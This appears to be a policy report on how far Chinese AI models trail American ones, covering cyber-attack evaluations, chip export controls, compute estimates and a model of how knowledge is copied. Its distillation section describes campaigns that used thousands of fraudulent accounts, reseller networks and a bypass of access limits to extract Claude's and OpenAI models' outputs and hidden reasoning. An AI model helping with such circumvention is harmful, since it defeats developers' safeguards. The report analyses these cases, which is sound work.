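Kimi K3 had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ten attempts at a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a separate test of 41 real software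 flaws, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. It achieved the most serious kind of result on none of the flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

The two institutes called these results preliminary because they could run only a few of their tests on Moonshot's model. Still, the shortfall was much larger than expected from Kimi K3's general scores. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this, since American safeguards block most of the outputs a rival could use to learn these skills.

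The next Chinese models did better. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong cyber abilities of the kind that Mythos Preview had first shown five months earlier. The paper was written by researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI.

Epoch's figures partly support them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a version of the index built only from cyber tests, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). That put the lag at six to seven months in mid-October, the figure given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet come out.

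UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, rates it level with Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. These differences are small enough to treat the models as tied. None of the simulated networks had people defending them, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

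Mythos 5 was about four months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap at the short end of UK AISI's estimated range in July. But neither model completed the institute's hardest cyber range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed. UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July while freely available models had become more capable. On its measure, the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has been steady since. Epoch's single estimate can't show a trend, but it falls within UK AISI's July estimate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

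### Unreleased models

Nearly all these figures count from a model's public release. Correcting them for the time each side holds its models back is simple in principle:

true lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose the public lag is three months, American companies hold a model for three months before release, and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The true lag is then five months.

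American companies probably wait longer than they used to before releasing their models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders in April 2026, and in June the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos, Martin reports. The strongest American models at the end of 2026 are unreleased. CAISI's comparison of the two countries covers only publicly released models. Raschka also counts only publicly available ones, and warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies are waiting longer, the public lag can shrink while the true lag stays the same. This may explain some of the narrowing on the Progress Index.

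Chinese developers may also have better models than the ones they release openly. A comparison of open with closed models leaves out any Chinese model whose developer sells access but keeps the parameters private, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-Max. In 2025 this made no difference, because Qwen3-Max and Alibaba's best open model had the same score on Epoch's index. It would matter if the strongest Chinese developers stopped publishing the parameters of their best models.

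The known cases of developers holding a model for a long time before release are American, so the published figures more likely understate the American lead than overstate it, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. An unreleased model brings its country only some of the benefits of a lead. Its developer can use it for research, including work on the next model, but other firms and allied governments get nothing from it until they have access.

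### Distance in ability

A seven-month lag is a larger capability gap now than in 2023 because the frontier has advanced faster since reasoning models appeared. Seven months of frontier progress equaled 3.5 ECI points before then and has equaled about 8 since. Chinese developers have therefore had to more than double their rate of improvement to stay seven months behind.

The measured gap rises and falls with each release. OpenAI's o3 was 7 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 in April 2025. The gap fell to 2 points in July, rose to 9 in November and 10 the following March, then fell to 5 when Kimi K3 came out. Progress at the frontier has since sped up again, with the record rising from 158.6 points in March 2026 to 174 in November, or roughly 23 points a year. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on this index, it would score 166, 8 points behind Fable 5.2. The true gap is probably larger, since Chinese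 models have tended to do worse on the ECI than on the Progress Index.

The Progress Index shows the same thing. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Fable 5.2 had 368. That 31-point gap was more than twice the roughly 14 points that the best public American score had gained between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the best American model by less time than R1 had at its launch.

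CAISI has published too few comparable scores to show whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In its May figures, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Epoch found a similar difference in October when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The best closed models did well on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

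On the ECI, the distance has widened since mid-2025, with one clear interruption when Kimi K3 appeared. Lag and distance matter for different purposes. A bank needs to know the lag because that is how long it has to repair its software before attackers get hold of today's best hacking model. A general who expects American and Chinese systems to meet in combat would care more about the distance when they do.

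## Computing power and the effect of export controls

The United States has a much larger lead over China in compute than in models, and its compute lead is growing. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces only a few per cent as much processing power as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Supporters of export controls argue that China would have caught up if it had enough chips, while opponents argue that it has kept pace despite the shortage.

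### What developers use compute for

Training a model is the most familiar use of computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that. 10,000 H100s would therefore finish the run in about 35 days.

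Before a final training run, a developer has to train many smaller models, most of which it discards, to find out which methods work. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that OpenAI used more compute for such research than for the final training runs of its released models. More compute lets researchers test more ideas at once, and on models closer in size to the final one.

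Serving users takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the model above wrote a million tokens on a long task, it would use 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and 60 million such tasks would use as much compute as its training. The compute available for serving users therefore limits how many people can use a model, how long it can work on a problem and how cheaply its developer can sell it.

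A developer short of compute can still train one strong model if it uses less compute for experiments and for serving customers. Tests of its best model would hardly reflect these cuts.

### Where the controls act

The controls extend as far up the supply chain as the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced circuits, and the Netherlands has never let it sell them to China. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck with 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing, which is older than the processes Nvidia's suppliers use. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way will not arrive until 2030.

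An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. As Chinese memory production grows, Epoch expects the main limit to start shifting by 2028 to the weaker performance of each chip.

American rules measure finished chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. MUFG's *Chip Wars* (2025) lists Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, at about 2,400 TPP and the H200 at 15,800. The H20 kept fast memory, so it suited running trained models much better than training them.

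A Chinese company can also use chips it doesn't own by renting them in a data centre abroad. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was legal for so long because of a 2009 decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS decided that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, and it confirmed that position in 2014, long before anyone trained a large language model.

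Controls on chipmaking machines and memory take years to have their full effect, because they limit future production. Controls on finished chips leave the chips already in China running. A ban on renting computing power to China can reduce its access within months.

### The size of the gap

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations study by Chris McGuire, estimates that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. McGuire's assumptions favour Huawei. According to The Wire China (2026), he assumed that it made 800,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, near the top of the published range, and that its output would rise to 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output still falls relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia is increasing production and improving its chips faster. TrendForce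 reports that, in the study's comparison of individual chips, the best American ones were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones and would be about seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

Epoch AI reached a similar result by analysing memory supply. It put Huawei's output below 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. For 2028, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it had only Chinese-made memory. Even if it also smuggled in ten times that amount, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

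| Comparison | Date | Chinese side as a share of the American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's | 2025 | About 5% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's | 2026 | 4% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's | 2026 | Under 4% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's | 2027 | 2% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Huawei's output with only Chinese memory, and Nvidia's | 2028 | About 1% | Epoch AI |
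| Best Chinese and American chips | Late 2027 | About 6% | TrendForce |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 data centres | November 2026 | About 7% | Epoch AI |

Chinese companies, including Huawei, delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (2026). If all of these chips had been as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would have provided about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. The American supply also includes AI chips designed by Google and Amazon. China had Nvidia chips too, which still made up more than half of its market that year.

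Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 18 per cent of the 946 megawatts Epoch estimated for Colossus 2 in September, so the Chinese site gets well under half as much computing from each watt. China has plenty of electricity, but that advantage is of little use while it lacks efficient chips.

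Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable total for China's computing power. Public estimates convert each chip into H100 equivalents by its peak speed, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that speed alone is an incomplete measure. It also argues that the US government needs better information on who uses restricted chips to enforce its export controls. Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest to count, and leaving them out understates the computing power available to China.

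Supporters of tighter controls also cite an estimate that the United States would have eleven times as much compute as China if controls were tightened. This is a forecast for two countries under a policy that Washington had not yet fully adopted, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for the companies Huawei and Nvidia.

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips for Chinese customers, including the H800, which fell just below the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits from 17 November 2023, which stopped sales of these chips too, and Nvidia then designed the even weaker H20.

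In December 2024, BIS added certain high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended American jurisdiction to some equipment made abroad. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

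The Trump administration then both tightened and loosened the controls. It halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In November it suspended for a year a new rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025). On 8 December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

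The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. The bureau (BIS), which had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, would now consider each application on its merits. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a chip's total shipments to China to half the number shipped to users in the United States, and require the buyer to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

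McGuire had calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would equal about 37 data centres the size of Horinger. Under the new cap, however, American customers would have to receive six million before China could receive three million.

In practice, Beijing blocked the trade. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that Washington had approved some sales but Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy. This was even though the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping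 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not moving in September.

The US government also addressed Chinese firms' indirect access to chips. On 31 May, BIS stated that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is located. Officials disagreed about whether this had always been the rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries. The lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

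The largest known case of suspected smuggling involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. The Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. If a quarter of that money bought chips that reached China, those chips would have cost about half as much as the Horinger site. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS published its rule on remote access within days.

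### The rules in December 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Together with the earlier measures, it leaves Chinese companies in this position:

| Route to American chips | Rule in force |
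|---|---|
| Buying H200s for use in China | Licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Buying Blackwell chips for use in China | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Buying through a subsidiary abroad | Licence, wherever the subsidiary is |
| Renting in a data centre abroad | The data centre's chips need a licence if it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP |
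| Shipping through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters |

The threshold for renting equals about 760 H200s, which would take about 15 months to complete the training run in the earlier example. The rule therefore makes it impractical to train a large model on one site's unlicensed capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total for all such customers, and that linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts at several separate sites, which would be of little use for one big training run but quite useful for experiments and for serving customers. Under US law, a supplier also breaks the rule only if it knows, or has good reason to know, how the data centre will use the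 chips.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some of the rented compute used for Chinese models was therefore still running in December.

Congress may further restrict China's access to AI chips through the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The main measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It would turn current agency policy into law, making it harder for a president to offer chips in negotiations with Beijing.

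### How a large compute gap can produce a short lag

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it had no obvious reason to understate the compute it used.

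At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed above, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, though in practice it would take longer because Huawei's chips are harder to use for training. Still, a country with a small fraction of American compute has enough to train a frontier-sized model if it concentrates its chips on one training run. Colossus 2 could do the same run in under three days, but finishing sooner would not make the model better.

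Algorithmic progress means that a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how researchers can separate this effect from the effect of larger training runs by combining capability scores with data on how much compute each model used. With this approach, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A follower who learns the same methods can therefore make up for scarce compute by waiting:

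lag in years = ln(g) / (ln(a) + ln(c))

Here g is how many times more compute the leader uses for training, a is the yearly gain in efficiency and c is the yearly growth in the size of training runs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and training runs stay the same size, an elevenfold compute advantage gives a lag of about 16 months. Doubling the advantage to 22 times adds less than five months, so the compute gap can grow a lot while the lag grows only a little. If training runs also double in size every year, the elevenfold advantage gives a lag of just under 12 months.

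By the same formula, the five-month lag at Kimi K3's release corresponds to only a twofold difference in training compute. So a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much it uses to train its best model. American companies have more customers to serve and more experiments to run, while Chinese developers have used foreign chips and can learn from American models through distillation. The shortage of chips may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to the growing popularity of open models that need less compute.

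The formula assumes that both sides get new methods at the same time and without using compute to find them. But researchers find most of these methods through experiments, which require compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If American companies kept their discoveries secret, a compute advantage would bring faster algorithmic progress as well as larger training runs, and the two effects would compound. The export controls could then lengthen the lag far more than the formula predicts, depending on how quickly discoveries spread.

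### Whether the controls worked

The controls have clearly made it harder for Chinese developers to get compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders cautioned against expecting their country to overtake the United States soon and pointed to the compute gap. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or excuse a weak product, but their companies also rent chips abroad, which is consistent with a shortage because buying chips at home would be easier if they were available.

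An executive at Huawei, which sells alternatives to the restricted American chips, said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia, which wants the controls lifted, also calls China's ability to build competitive AI systems "a fact" and cites Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware. That may be true of the quality of the systems, but it does not address the low estimates of how many chips Huawei can make.

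The strongest objection to the controls is that they have given China's chipmakers a protected market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Before the controls, those Chinese companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and software. Now their orders fund Huawei's research, and their engineers are learning to use its products.

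The objection is right about demand, but a larger share of the market doesn't mean that China has more chips. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that domestic production will rise from 17 per cent of the market in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. If a country goes from buying 1 million foreign chips and 200,000 domestic ones to buying 250,000 foreign chips and 300,000 domestic ones, the domestic share rises from 17 to 55 per cent while the total falls by more than half. Bernstein expects Chinese capacity to exceed demand by 2028, whereas McGuire expects the shortage to get worse. McGuire's forecast looks more plausible for advanced chips, since Epoch reached a similar result by analysing memory supplies. Neither study rules out a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking after 2028, when the extra revenue would matter most.

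China also wanted its own chip industry before the US export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and in 2026 it turned away American chips that the US government was willing to let it buy. The controls probably strengthened this policy, but lifting them would not end it.

Chinese developers are making progress with domestic chips, especially for running trained models for users. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This frees Nvidia chips for other work. It also shows that Huawei's chips are good enough for a commercial service, though not that they are plentiful or that DeepSeek could train its best model on them. Training is harder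 because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang. If Meituan is right, domestic chips can already support large training runs, though using them probably costs more than using Nvidia's.

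The effect on the capability gap is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls. A steady lag of several months could mean that the controls stopped them from catching up, or equally that the controls made little difference because Chinese developers got what they needed in other ways. Epoch's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The US government has also changed the rules nearly every year, and chips bought under earlier rules remain in use. In 2025 more than half of China's new AI chips still came from Nvidia, so models released in 2026 are weak evidence of how Chinese developers would fare without Nvidia chips.

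The controls have probably lengthened the lag by some months, since compute helps at every stage of development and Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get it. They have produced nothing close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes stricter controls would bring. The remote-access rule will be a better test of the controls' effect than most earlier rules, because it cuts off a known source of compute by a known date. If rented chips have kept Chinese developers close behind, their lag should start to grow in the second half of 2027, unless Beijing lets them buy the H200s.

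## How American progress reaches Chinese developers

The third premise of the race argument, that faster American development keeps or widens the lead, assumes that the two countries progress independently. But Chinese developers learn from American ones, so an American advance can speed up both. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), goes further, arguing that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. American acceleration does seem to speed up Chinese developers, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch up.

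### How knowledge crosses over

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that an approach works. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed that letting a model work longer on a problem improved results at scale, which researchers had only speculated about until then. Competitors could then concentrate on that approach. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. That gap is only a rough guide to the speed of copying, because DeepSeek may have started on the idea before it saw o1.

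Published research goes further by explaining the method. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Anyone could read the paper immediately, but OpenAI needed years to make full use of it. OpenAI, another American company, benefited most, as one would expect when most of the leading developers are in one country.

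An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model and saves them the cost of the initial training. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. This route matters less now that the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run stable. Arbel and Tokson list poaching researchers among the main channels, but they give no example of someone taking a method from an American company to a Chinese one, so it is hard to say how much hiring contributes.

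Theft could transfer everything, including a model's parameters, in the time it takes to copy the files. The two professors consider AI companies' data centres softer targets than classified government facilities. They mention at least one known breach in which an intruder took proprietary data, but do not attribute it to China. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model for many users.

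Distillation lies somewhere between these routes. It transfers a model's behaviour but not its parameters or the methods used to make it, and it can begin the day the model goes on sale.

### The copying-delay model

A simple model shows what these routes do to the race. Suppose the leader's ability rises by g points a year, and the follower reaches each level τ (tau) years after the leader did. If the leader's ability at time t is A(t), the follower's is A(t − τ). The lag is always τ, and the distance in ability is:

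distance = g × τ

With a six-month delay (τ = 0.5) and a leader gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the distance between leader and follower is 7.5 points. If the leader speeds up to 25 points a year, the delay stays at six months, but the distance grows to 12.5 points over the next six months. It then stops growing because the follower is copying the faster progress.

The race argument assumes something different, namely that the follower keeps its old speed when the leader accelerates. Starting from the same six-month lag, the two assumptions lead to very different results after two years:

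| Leader | Follower | Lag | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 15 points a year | Stays at 15 points a year | 6 months | 7.5 points |
| Speeds up to 25 | Stays at 15 | 13 months | 27.5 points |
| Speeds up to 25 | Copies after six months | 6 months | 12.5 points |

The history of the gap looks much more like copying. If Chinese developers had started seven months behind and kept improving by 6 points a year when the American pace rose to 14 in September 2024, they would have been almost 16 months behind by July 2026. Instead, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. This rules out a constant Chinese pace, but it does not prove that copying caused the speedup, since Chinese developers could have sped up for other reasons, such as better chips or more money.

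The growth rates of individual companies fit the copying model less well. In July 2026, the blogger scaling01 calculated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Extending those trends, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after its launch. A copying delay of five or six months would have put that date in September or early October. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model than Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index in late October. If that result carries over to Epoch's index, the actual date was between the two predictions and closer to the copying model's.

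If the model is roughly right, China's lag in months can grow only if American advances take longer to reach Chinese developers. Faster American progress alone would widen the gap in capabilities, but it would not give the United States extra time to test an AI system or negotiate a treaty before China has the same abilities.

The model also helps separate two claims that Arbel and Tokson make together. They are right that American racing speeds up China, since the follower's pace in the example rises from 15 points a year to 25. Their stronger claim, that racing may pull competitors in, requires the lag to shrink as the leader speeds up. They suggest this could happen if companies in a hurry neglect security, which makes theft easier. It could also happen if a new idea turns a contest over chips, where the United States has the advantage, into one over algorithms, where Chinese developers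 can compete. R1 fits the second explanation, because the lag was unusually short when it appeared. But R1 is a single case, and the lag has been longer for much of the time since.

### When a fixed delay is the wrong assumption

The delay varies by technology. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leaders have kept their advantage for decades in stealth aircraft and chipmaking lithography. Success in those fields depends on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody has written down. AI development shares some of these requirements, since a Chinese company that knows exactly how to train a model may still lack the chips to do it.

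The best argument for acceleration is that AI is starting to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *2028* argues that a compute advantage will turn into better algorithms even faster as models help build their successors. In the copying model, if the leader's yearly gain doubles every year while the delay stays at six months, the distance also doubles every year. The delay itself would grow if a company used its best model only for its own research, because rivals would have no outputs to distil and might not know what was possible.

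Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity eventually limiting progress, and think a competitor could catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers already use American models in their own AI research, so a better American research assistant can also speed up research in both countries. Nobody has yet observed a company whose AI improves itself without much human help, so the dispute is about how far to extrapolate present trends.

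A developer that adds its own discoveries to what it copies can shorten the lag and might eventually take the lead, which it could never do by copying alone. Copying can also slow the leader by reducing its income. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this complaint about Kimi K3, arguing that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models and so slow progress.

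### The evidence on distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal only its text, so a rival has to work with that. The rival can train its own model to reproduce good answers, have the stronger model invent practice tasks, or have it grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The most useful text is the stronger model's reasoning, because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer.

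The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It accuses three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
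| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So distillation can start almost immediately after a release, and most of the delay must come from the training and testing that follow.

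Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access limits. Anthropic has not released the underlying data, and it uses the findings to argue for chip controls it already wanted. Still, its account is specific enough that large-scale distillation very likely happened.

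The accusations against Moonshot over Kimi K3 are weaker. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and researchers' objections that a model's outputs are not under copyright.

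Xian's dates omit the first release of Fable 5, which Anthropic put out on 9 June and withdrew three days later. Counting those days, Moonshot had up to 18 days of access. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic says it did. The reply is therefore a good argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable, but it does little to rebut the charge that Moonshot distils American models.

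Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, also denied that K3 was a replica of existing models and credited its performance to the company's own designs. Ball conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His concession carries some weight because he works for a competitor and was attacking the model at the time. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center attributes K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources, and Beijing rejects the accusations as baseless.

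OpenAI made a further accusation on 30 September. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. The activity began in early July and grew to 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of it, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for this. Moonshot had announced K3 on 16 July, before most of these prompts, so the operation can explain little of K3's performance, but it could have helped with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

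### How much distillation contributes

Outsiders don't know how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic believes their progress depends on it "in significant part" but has published no measurement. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the outputs of American models, which only the Chinese developers could do.

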